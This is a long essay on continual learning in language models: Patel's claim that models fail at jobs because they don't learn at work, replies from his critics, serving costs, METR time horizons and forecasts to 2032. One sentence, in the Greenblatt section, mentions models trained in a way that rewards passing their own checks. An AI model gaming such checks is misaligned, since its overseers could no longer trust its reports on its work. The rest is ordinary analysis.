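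A company may refuse to share even a lesson that would help everyone. Most business data stays out of training by default, and a firm's contracts with its clients may forbid it from sharing their information. It also may not want to teach its competitors. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, co-founder of the start-up Engram, says that much of what people want a model to learn is private or "even conflicting" between companies. Engram's founders have a commercial interest in that view because the company trains a separate adapter for each team. But even Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

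Engram's other founder, Dan Biderman, hopes people will one day be able to take the skills they develop with an AI to their next job without taking their old employer's secrets, which he calls a "holy grail". Human employees do this imperfectly, with the help of contracts and professional ethics. Software would have to separate a skill from a secret before sharing the skill, and both may come from the same transcript.

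Other knowledge is safe to share but doesn't help anywhere else. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. A researcher at the dinner said this was an ordinary image-recognition problem and that training a model to solve it would be easy. Patel answers that the training would have to suit the way one lab prepares its slides, and the next lab would need its own. If much of a job consists of such details, pooling will help a new copy less than the popular claim suggests, because the copy will have to learn those details where it works.

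### The cost of a private fork

If companies won't pool their experience, each could have its own fork of the model, but a small company might find one very expensive to run. To produce a token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory and then calculate with them. Reading takes much longer than calculating, so providers process many users' texts together and read the weights once for the whole batch. A batch can contain only texts that use the same weights, so a small company's fork would have few texts to share each reading.

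Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, works out the efficient size of a batch in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. He ignores the time needed to read each user's context and finds the point where the chips spend as long calculating as they do reading weights:

batch size = (calculation speed ÷ memory speed) × (all weights ÷ weights used per token)

The first ratio is about 300 on most current chips. Pope takes the second to be 8 for the model DeepSeek V3, which gives a batch of 300 × 8 = 2,400 texts at once. That may be low, because he also says the model uses only about 37 billion of its 700 billion weights for each token, which would make the second ratio about 19 and the batch about 5,700.

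Patel uses a figure of more than 2,400 and estimates that someone running a private fork alone might pay a penalty of 100 times or more. Pope's numbers make this plausible. In the time the chips take to read one weight, they could use it about 300 times, but a single user needs it only once per token. A bank with thousands of employees and agents could fill a batch on its own fork. An accounting firm with thirty staff couldn't, so it would have a strong reason to use a shared model.

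Patel's estimate applies to forks in which all the weights may have changed. Adapters are much cheaper, because the large weights W stay the same for everyone and only two small blocks, A and B, are private:

output = Wx + BAx

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) explains that the chips can calculate Wx for many companies in one batch and then add each company's own BAx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights and an adapter of the size used in *CLaaS*, the private part adds about 1.6% to the calculation. With the serving system in *Scute* (2026), each extra customer added 0.05 to 0.16 milliseconds per token, and in one test the total rose from 35.4 milliseconds with one customer to 36.1 with sixteen. At that rate, 1,000 customers in one batch would add 50 to 160 milliseconds per token, which users would notice. The computing resources needed for private forks therefore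 depend heavily on whether an adapter can hold everything a company needs its model to learn, and nobody has tested that over months of real work.

A company that keeps its experience in a fork would also find it hard to switch providers. Patel compares this to firing an employee with months of knowledge about the organisation and training a replacement from scratch. Keeping the experience in notes would make switching easier, since a different model can read them.

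### Does the millionth copy learn anything new?

Even if copies pooled everything they learned, each additional copy doing the same job might add less. Patel argued in December 2025 that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspected that the benefit would follow a power law in the number of copies. In that case, if going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 removed a third of the remaining mistakes, removing a third of the rest would take 100,000 copies.

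A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that consulting might not have many rare cases, but lots of other jobs do. The reader expects that in AI research or physical work, even the billionth copy will see something important that all the others missed. The reader adds that an AI that can fully replace a person is worth far more than one that still needs the person's help, so the last few rare cases could matter a lot.

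A calculation shows how both could be right. If each copy does one task, the chance that at least one of N copies encounters a case that occurs in a fraction f of tasks is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

| How often the case comes up | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 tasks | Over 99.9% | Practically 100% |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 9.5% | Practically 100% |
| Once in 1,000,000 tasks | 0.1% | 63% |

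The first 1,000 copies encounter nearly all the common cases, as Patel says, and the rest add mainly rare ones. The value of those rare cases depends on the job. An accounting firm can usually tolerate getting a one-in-a-million invoice wrong, but a single unusual result could change the direction of a research project.

Averaging would also dilute what one copy learned from a rare case that no other copy had met. So even with a million copies running, one could come across the case without the model learning anything from it, unless someone noticed that the case mattered.

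By August 2026, Patel was predicting that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" once models learn from deployment, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and improve fastest. In December he had expected no runaway advantage, partly because rivals would soon copy any method that worked. He doesn't explain how he reconciles the two views. Both could be true if the leading company kept moving its copies into new kinds of work, where the first thousand copies would again have a lot to learn.

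## Is the lack of continual learning a bottleneck for AI progress?

Patel's predictions about deployment matter only if learning on the job is very valuable. He has been the best-known defender of that view since June 2025, when he published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Researchers already knew about the technical problem. Dohare and colleagues had published their work on plasticity in 2024, and Google's Titans followed that December. Patel added the economic claim that language models can't replace most employees because they don't improve at work.

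### Patel's argument

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast. Models rewrote automatic transcripts, picked clips to post and co-wrote essays with him. Language models should be good at these short, purely language-based tasks, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He was most bothered that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing what the audience liked and thinking about it. He concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

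Patel doubts that better instructions from users can replace practice. He imagines teaching the saxophone to a line of beginners. The first student gets one attempt, and when she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced, and fails, so the teacher improves the notes for the third. Patel says this would never work. In August 2026 he told the story again on the Dwarkesh Podcast, this time with an infinite line of students who write notes for one another, and argued that no text they produced would let the next student play well on the first try.

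He also considered two workarounds. Reinforcement learning could improve a model at one of his tasks, but somebody would have to build a practice environment for it, which his editors never needed. The other was to use long sessions with summaries, but he thought these lost too much information. Claude Code once undid an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

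The essay's most quoted forecast assumes that AI progress stops. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had said on the podcast that even then, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel replied that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected models to do many separate tasks fairly well, but thought firms would still need people who could build up context. For example, Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it. The forecast can't be tested because progress didn't stop, but his reasons apply to current models too.

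### Would better notes have been enough?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) that several of Patel's complaints have simple fixes. Patel had found that a model co-writing an essay made bad suggestions until he rewrote a paragraph to show what he wanted, and that it lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggests saving such examples and loading them at the start of every session. He also suggests that programmers explain the lost optimisation in a code comment, so that the model will have the reason in its context whenever it might change that line.

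Both fixes are sensible. In the later experiment with abstracts and charts, notes on people's corrections improved the agent's first drafts, but by much less than the difference between a 5 and a 9.

Mowshowitz also compares the investment in training people with the investment in AI systems. An American doctor spends four years at college, four at medical school and about four more in residency, and many employees in other fields cost their employers more than they bring in for years. A hundred hours spent on podcast tools is very little by comparison. A firm that spent as much on an AI system as on a new employee might get a far better result. However, much of a doctor's training supplies general medical knowledge, which a language model already has. Patel's complaint is about the later stage, when a qualified newcomer spends a few months learning how one hospital works.

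Mowshowitz isn't even sure that the saxophone example holds. He points out that the notes could run to millions of tokens, the students could write programs to help them, and a teacher of AI students can send in the same student in the same state as often as necessary. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play almost perfectly. But that would take an engineering project for a single skill, and Patel's editors didn't learn their skills that way.

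The analogy is weaker in assuming a complete beginner. Patel's students have never touched a saxophone, while a language model starts most office jobs already knowing much of the trade. A professional saxophonist who reads a band's notes on its arrangements could probably play with the band that evening. "Apply the threshold per item" is a note of this sort, since the model already knows how to book an expense. Notes fail when the job needs a skill that the reader lacks and text can't supply, as happened with the rambling model in *WHALE*. Patel and his critics disagree largely about how much of an ordinary job requires such skills.

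### Lambert's answer: give the model more context

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote on the blog Interconnects that Patel was describing "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models already pick up subtle preferences quickly but that nobody gives them the material. He knew of no one who had put all the context of their job into a form that a model could easily read. By one model's estimate, everything he had published on Interconnects came to about 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into an existing context window, but he had never tried putting it all into one.

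Lambert also thinks Patel is wrong to ask for AI that learns the way people do. Engineers stopped trying to copy birds once they had an aeroplane to improve, and he expects AI systems to learn continually in their own way, just as they reason in their own way. They could then be very valuable without being drop-in replacements for employees.

A context window can hold more than a year of notes if the agent adds to them sparingly. Suppose an agent has a context window of a million tokens, keeps half of it free for its current task and writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day. The other half fills up after 50 days. If the agent moves the details into files and adds only 1,000 tokens a day to its permanent notes, the space lasts 500 days. By then the firm will probably have switched to a newer model, which can take over the files and condense them.

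Writing good notes is harder than storing them, because the agent has to guess what a fresh copy won't know. Developers could train this skill. A model would finish a task and write notes, a fresh copy would use them on a related task, and the reward would depend on how well the fresh copy did. Claude Fable 5 already took better notes than its predecessors, so part of the gap that Patel noticed in 2025 has probably closed.

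More context can't help with experience that nobody records. Lambert's 500,000 tokens contain his finished posts but not the drafts he abandoned or his reasons for abandoning them. An accountant may have grown wary of a supplier over several phone calls without writing down why. Software that records calls and meetings would capture some of this, but it would reduce everyone's privacy, and the model would still have to work out which of the recorded hours mattered.

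### Why Sutskever, Karpathy and Sutton think something is missing

Some of the field's best-known researchers agree with Patel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, did so on the podcast in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to the interview quotes his reason, which is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". An employee who hears the per-item rule for laptops will apply it to chairs and perhaps ask whether it covers software licences, while a model that generalises badly may need a note for each case. The bank's customer-service agents in *Learning on the Job* had roughly this problem, since rules learned on other tasks hardly helped them with a new one.

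If Sutskever is right, continual learning alone won't be enough. A model that updated its weights every night but generalized poorly from what it learned would still learn an accounting job slowly. So some of the weakness Patel attributes to frozen weights may come from how models learn in general, including during their original training.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He compared a model's context window to what a person takes in during a day. People seem to distil some of that into the brain while they sleep, he said, but language models have no such stage and start each session with the same weights. The "dreaming" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products only rewrites notes and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is at most half of what Karpathy described. He expects a major change in the algorithms behind language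 models.

Richard Sutton argues that the world is too complex to prepare for, so an agent has to keep learning while it acts. He objects to synthetic data for the same reason. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the 2024 work on plasticity, told Transformer that many people who post about AI think only of language models, while many academics also have robots in mind. A robot can run into far more surprises than a program that handles text, so Sutton's argument is stronger for physical work than for problems that can be fully described in a short text.

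### Greenblatt's answer: a gap of degree

In a comment under Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, agreed that learning on the job is very useful and that AI wouldn't automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he denied that human learning is different in kind from reinforcement learning. He suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either by seeing the result or by hearing from a colleague, and then adjust.

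Greenblatt thinks models do this worse for two reasons. They are poor at judging their own work, particularly when training rewards them for passing their own checks. They also learn less from each example, which researchers call low sample efficiency. An employee who books the ten laptops as an asset and later sees ten cheap machines in the asset register may spot the mistake without help and never repeat it. A model might miss the mistake, and even if it noticed, it might need training on many such cases to change its habit.

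His estimates of computing power show how large the second gap is. He put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ calculations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ before long:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If a model could learn as much from each calculation as a person does, a single training run would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning and produce a vastly superhuman model. The models of 2025 weren't vastly superhuman, so their training must have been much less efficient than human learning. They could still be so capable because training at this scale can make up for inefficient learning. Developers can build thousands of practice tasks, use more computation for each lesson, and teach a skill once for all copies of a model.

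Patel pointed out in December 2025 that AI companies were paying a whole industry to build practice environments that taught models to browse the web or use Excel. He argued that if a humanlike learner were close, this training would soon be pointless, because the model could learn Excel at work as a person does. People who expected AGI within a few years therefore should not have been excited about it. That conclusion is too strong, since firms whose employees learn quickly still send them on courses, and teaching Excel once is cheaper than having a million copies each work it out. But Patel was right that the companies weren't behaving as if their models could pick up such skills on their own.

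Greenblatt also objected that other weaknesses were holding models back first. In software engineering, agents in June 2025 couldn't match people who had three hours for a task, and he blamed this mostly on confusion and poor agentic skills. Better learning on the job would not have fixed either. If he was right, agents should have improved enormously once developers dealt with those weaknesses, even if their weights stayed frozen after release.

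### Mathematics in 2026

AI models have improved enormously. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. That same autumn, AI settled hundreds of other important questions, some of which leading mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

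Models with fixed weights did this, so the hardest intellectual work doesn't always require continual learning. Patel's essay was about jobs and didn't claim otherwise. He said that raw intelligence isn't the main reason people are useful, but this now seems to apply only to certain kinds of work, since raw ability turned out to be very useful in mathematics.

An open problem is also unusually well suited to a system that can't learn on the job. The problem is fully stated, most of the relevant theory is in published papers that the model trained on, and a proof can be checked line by line. During those 88 hours the system must have used early findings to guide later attempts, and it probably had to carry them beyond a single context window. That is some evidence that notes and summaries work, but the system didn't need to retain any of those findings after it finished the proof.

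The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find whole new fields of mathematics. Mathematicians develop a taste for good questions over many years, so lasting experience could matter here. The reason could equally be that nobody has found a way to reward good questions in training. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability.

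### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

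To find a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which in a simple form is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model has an 80% chance on a task of about 7 hours and a 20% chance on one of 108 hours.

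The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour estimate anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

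Even 12 hours of work usually involves some learning. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Agents now handle such tasks using their context and notes, which weakens Patel's complaint that summaries lose information, at least in programming.

But METR designed its tasks not to need experience of a particular workplace, so that people and models would start on equal terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, written for an earlier set of tasks, compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that rule, an accountant who spends 20 minutes on each of 6,000 invoices has done a 20-minute task 6,000 times,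 although the work fills a 2,000-hour working year. An agent with a horizon of 27 hours, or even 2,700, could therefore still book the laptops wrongly every morning.

| | Famous open problem | METR task | Year of invoices at one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Published mathematics | General expertise and the instructions | General expertise and the firm's own habits |
| Check on the result | A proof | Usually automatic scoring | A colleague, months later or never |
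| Help from earlier work in the same place | Little | None, by design | A lot |

METR's original 2025 paper suggests that people work much faster in a familiar workplace. On a handful of METR's own software issues, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who regularly maintained the code. If that ratio held more widely, a job that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an experienced employee between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. The sample is tiny, but the size of the gap supports Patel's view that experience is a large part of what an employer pays for.

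### The evidence from real work

Models do worse on tasks without a clear score. Some of METR's November tests depended on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

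Missing experience could explain the first result, because METR's staff have spent years learning which evaluations work. It's a less likely explanation for the second, since judging an argument requires little knowledge of METR. Training that rewards checkable answers could explain both. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the models METR's rejected designs, with the reasons for rejecting them, and seeing whether the models' next designs were better.

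In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general ability. This is a better test of Patel's claim than a maths problem, because the tasks come from a workplace. But a model can fall short because it doesn't know the organisation, has poor judgement or makes careless mistakes, and only the first would improve much with time in the job.

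*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmarks suggest that a model can complete tasks 33 times as long as those it completes in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Familiarity might account for much of that. If OpenAI's figure is based on how long its own employees take, and they are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, the remaining gap is a factor of about 2 to 7. The rest could come from vague instructions, results that are hard to check, or the benchmark figure, which Naam converted from scores on Epoch's index because METR hadn't measured it directly. The data fit Patel's argument but don't show that learning on the job would close the gap. Giving an agent the right documents on its first day might also close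 much of it, as Lambert would expect.

There is still no long record of one agent in one job. To support Patel's view, such a record would have to show an agent and a new employee starting at about the same standard, with the employee pulling ahead over several months even though the agent had good notes. If the employee was already ahead in the first week, something other than continual learning would be the bottleneck.

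### Jobs and AI research may need different things

Patel still believes that models lack learning abilities they need for many tasks at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Yet he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers soon. He reconciles these views by arguing that AI research is more like mathematics than video editing, because researchers can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model smarter.

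Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had made a similar point in reply to the 2025 essay. He argued that once AI can program better than any person, it will speed up research on everything else, including continual learning. A weakness that keeps AI out of most offices might then barely delay AI progress, provided that AI research doesn't depend much on the missing ability.

There is evidence that much AI progress doesn't depend on continual learning. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The models used did not learn on the job as people do.

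The rest may be harder to automate. The researcher Cindy Wu objected to Patel that somebody has to define a good measure before AI can improve on it, and that defining one is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. That seems right for making models more capable in general, but less convincing for deciding whether a model is safe or useful to a particular customer. METR's failed experiment with AI-designed evaluations suggests that models aren't yet good at inventing such tests.

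Unlike the accountant's firm, AI companies can also work around the problem by training their next model on their own research records. Each release could then begin with months of the company's experience already in its weights.

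## How soon might continual learning be solved?

Forecasts of when continual learning will be solved range from 2026 to well into the 2030s. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how AI research will go, and partly because they use "solved" for very different achievements.

### Four achievements that could count

Take the accountant's firm again. A developer might claim to have solved continual learning once it offered the firm any of these:

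- Useful notes: the agent writes down the per-item rule, finds it when it matters and applies it correctly, while its weights stay fixed.
- Retraining on usage: the developer keeps training one shared model on what its users do, so every copy makes common mistakes less often.
- Weights for each customer: the firm's own version of the model trains on the firm's corrections every day and gets no worse at anything else.
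- Human-like learning: the agent picks up the whole job about as fast as a new employee, including things nobody wrote down, such as which suppliers to distrust.

Human-like learning is much the hardest, because the model would have to learn from as few examples as a person does.

### Forecasts from 2025 and early 2026

Patel (2025) made the best-known forecast in June, and Kokotajlo replied in a comment. Patel added detail in December. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there.

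| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei, August 2025 | Continual learning, not defined | None, but it may be "not as difficult as it seems" |
| Patel, December 2025 | A product that its developer calls continual learning | Probably 2026 |
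| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Douglas, by January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |

Patel sets the most precise target: an AI video editor that, six months after being hired, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to build this kind of learning into language models, but he noted that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. He expected a "broken early version" first, because companies hurry to release whatever they have. In December he compared the problem to in-context learning, which proved powerful in GPT-3 in 2020 and which developers are still improving.

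Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay. His date is earlier because he expected AI programmers to start greatly speeding up research in early 2028, so that an advance that seems due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. In his scenario *AI 2027*, developers start with a clumsy method, fine-tuning every week and then every day on more and more data from real work, and replace it with something more elegant within months. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz was also inclined to bet against Patel's date, but he wanted the terms spelled out first.

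Douglas made his prediction on the No Priors podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

### How the 2026 prediction turned out

By early December 2026, models' notes had largely become useful. *When Memories Get Good* had predicted that better memory and longer contexts would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, partly because newer models were less prone to bring up notes where they didn't belong. Claude Fable 5's results with its own files fit that prediction, and so did the results of *SCLATE*, where every model did better with memory than without it.

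Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, includes an advertisement for an agent called Grok Bot, which his team uses to suggest edits from a file of notes on his preferences. This is close to what Mowshowitz recommended in 2025. The advertisement says the agent saves Patel's editors hours of searching through footage, which suggests that he still employs editors.

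Retraining on usage also exists, but mainly at Cursor, which does it every five hours. Most developers still take months. In September, Patel discussed the question with Millidge, John Schulman (a co-founder of OpenAI, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines) and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, the three researchers expect the gap between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, and would call continual learning solved only at that last stage. Cursor is close to meeting that standard, but a single shared model released every hour could still get the accountant's laptops wrong.

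Training separate weights for each customer has barely begun. Engram trains an adapter for each team, and the Chinese company Mind Lab wants to make training a model as simple as using one, as 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) reports. But O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates for one firm or task, models trained by imitation or distillation start to lose their older, general abilities. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities but adds little new knowledge.

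This result is less encouraging than the published experiment in which a model learned three skills in a row through self-distillation without loss of performance. Both results could be right, because three is far fewer than hundreds. A firm that updated its model every working day would make about 250 updates in a year.

Human-like learning had not arrived. On 24 November Patel was still saying that GPT-6 couldn't do his video editor's job. Video games offer a smaller test. In January the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. It gave a 20% chance that AI would match the win rate of a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2. Neither forecast allowed special training for the game.

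Claude Fable 5 settled the Pokémon forecast in June by finishing Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, not far from a child's time. Planned Obsolescence argues that the fairest comparison is the amount of computation each learner needs. A child's brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a frontier model does about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token:

10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 2,500 tokens a second

Fable 5 learned the game with less computation than the child would, unless it averaged more than 2,500 tokens a second over the 50 hours. But its training data probably included a great deal about Pokémon, which would have given it an advantage.

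Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because agents had less to memorise about it. By mid-August, they had won 6 of 10 games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher, even with software designed for the game. A top player with 50 hours' practice would do much better.

Douglas's prediction was roughly right if he meant notes that make an agent noticeably better at its work, but it will almost certainly fail if he meant what Patel meant. Patel's forecast that 2026 would bring partial versions has held up well, although the companies gave them names such as "dreaming" and "real-time RL".

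### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

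That forecast is about expertise, but it also bears on continual learning. The best video editors are good partly because they learn what each new client wants. An AI that matched them would have to learn this too, or manage without it. Patel's new date therefore implies that human-like learning will arrive about two years earlier than his old date implied.

Patel's view of what models lack hasn't changed, but his view of how developers will fix it has. In December 2025 he ridiculed the idea that automated researchers could invent human-like learning without having "the basic learning capabilities that children have". He compared it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. Eleven months later, he expects narrow skill at AI research to produce general ability, with as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

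The results in mathematics persuaded Patel because he thinks AI research benefits from the same persistence and wide knowledge. For example, Douglas has argued to him that researchers could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining known ideas. Patel also commissioned a study of training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, mainly through improved filtering and synthetic data. This data work requires no expertise outside AI, so it should be relatively easy to automate.

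AI companies already rely heavily on such help. At OpenAI, the researchers in the top 10% for AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Those figures measure what the agents cost, so they don't show how much faster the research went.

### Will automated research get there first?

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on 27 November. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as learning too little from each example to "melt away relatively quickly" after that, leaving AI that learns quickly and flexibly from all sorts of experience.

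Erdil doubts this feedback loop will be so powerful. Better AI would have to keep finding better methods through many rounds of improvement, with roughly the same computing power and real-world data. He gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil nevertheless expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game shop. This would be impressive because many of those games are obscure. But the prediction, as Patel summarises it, doesn't limit how much the AI can practise, so an AI could fulfil it while learning far more slowly than a person.

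Greenblatt's 2025 comment agrees with Kokotajlo on the order of events but not on the dates. He expected full automation of AI research before any model learned on the job as efficiently as the best people, and his median for dramatic change was around 2032. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will be superhuman at some of the engineering within a few years. He says this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". He had already argued on Interconnects that scaling alone would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, so he may expect users to stop noticing the problem before anyone solves it in Patel's sense.

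Automated research should help most where experiments produce quick, reliable results. Forgetting is a good target because researchers can measure it within hours of a training run. Continual Learning Bench costs only tens of dollars a run, so automated researchers could try thousands of ideas on it. Patel's goal, an AI editor that knows a channel as well as a person does after six months, is much slower to test because each new method needs its own six-month trial.

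Simulated jobs could shorten the wait if success in them carried over to real ones. Millidge raised this worry in Patel's September discussion, when asked why there might be no superintelligence by 2036. He described a future in which models excel at everything people turn into a benchmark but don't generalise beyond it, and continual learning remains unsolved. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

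### Many partial methods, none proven at scale

An optimist could read the technical work as showing that most of the necessary techniques already exist, including sparse updates, self-distillation and Nested Learning. Google Research's *The sleep framework* offers another way for language models to retain what they learn. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that if such techniques scale up, AGI may be closer than people expect.

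Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubts that it will be enough. Liu says that to learn as people do, a model would have to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. Existing methods mostly address the overwriting and leave people to prepare the data.

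IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that a company called Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself. The model then beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of command-line tasks that were kept out of its training. This is encouraging for gathering data, since nobody had to choose what the model learned from. But office work seldom gives feedback as clear as a command line's, which shows immediately whether a command has worked.

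Investors and researchers are also putting money and careers into the problem. Sutton and Javed want Oak Lab to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital. That is about what a human brain uses. Companies like Oak Lab, Engram and Mind Lab make it more likely that someone will test the less fashionable ideas at a useful scale. They aren't much evidence that a solution is close, because people also start companies to work on problems that take decades.

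### From a working idea to a product

Even a method that works in the laboratory could take years to reach businesses that use language models. In a 2025 essay, Patel cited OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, as a warning. It came out about two years after GPT-4, even though training a model on maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple. Mowshowitz replied that most of that time went on having the idea and committing to it. He estimated that full implementation took about four months once OpenAI knew the idea worked.

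If Mowshowitz is right, we can infer little about 2028 from the absence of any large-scale demonstration in December 2026. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar point in reply to Patel. He thinks that AGI may take a long time but that this limitation could last until somebody discovers "a magic trick" that removes it, as happened with reasoning.

Continual learning may take longer to turn into a product than reasoning did. OpenAI could train o1 once, test it and serve the same weights to everyone. Separate weights for each customer need separate tests and are harder to serve efficiently. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a developer computes offline and shares among many users. Large companies might get their own models next, because a model thoroughly trained on a company's code and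 habits could be worth more than a senior engineer on $200,000 a year. A service that retrains a big customer's model every night seems quite likely within two or three years, even if human-like learning takes much longer.

Human-like learning could also take much longer than any of the median dates suggest. Patel pointed out in 2025 that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in five years. He argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would make this growth impossible to sustain after 2030, and progress would then depend mostly on new ideas. The chance of a breakthrough in any given year would then fall. On that view, a forecaster who gives even odds by 2032 shouldn't be nearly certain of success by 2036.

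## What follows for the argument that AI no smarter than people could cause catastrophe?

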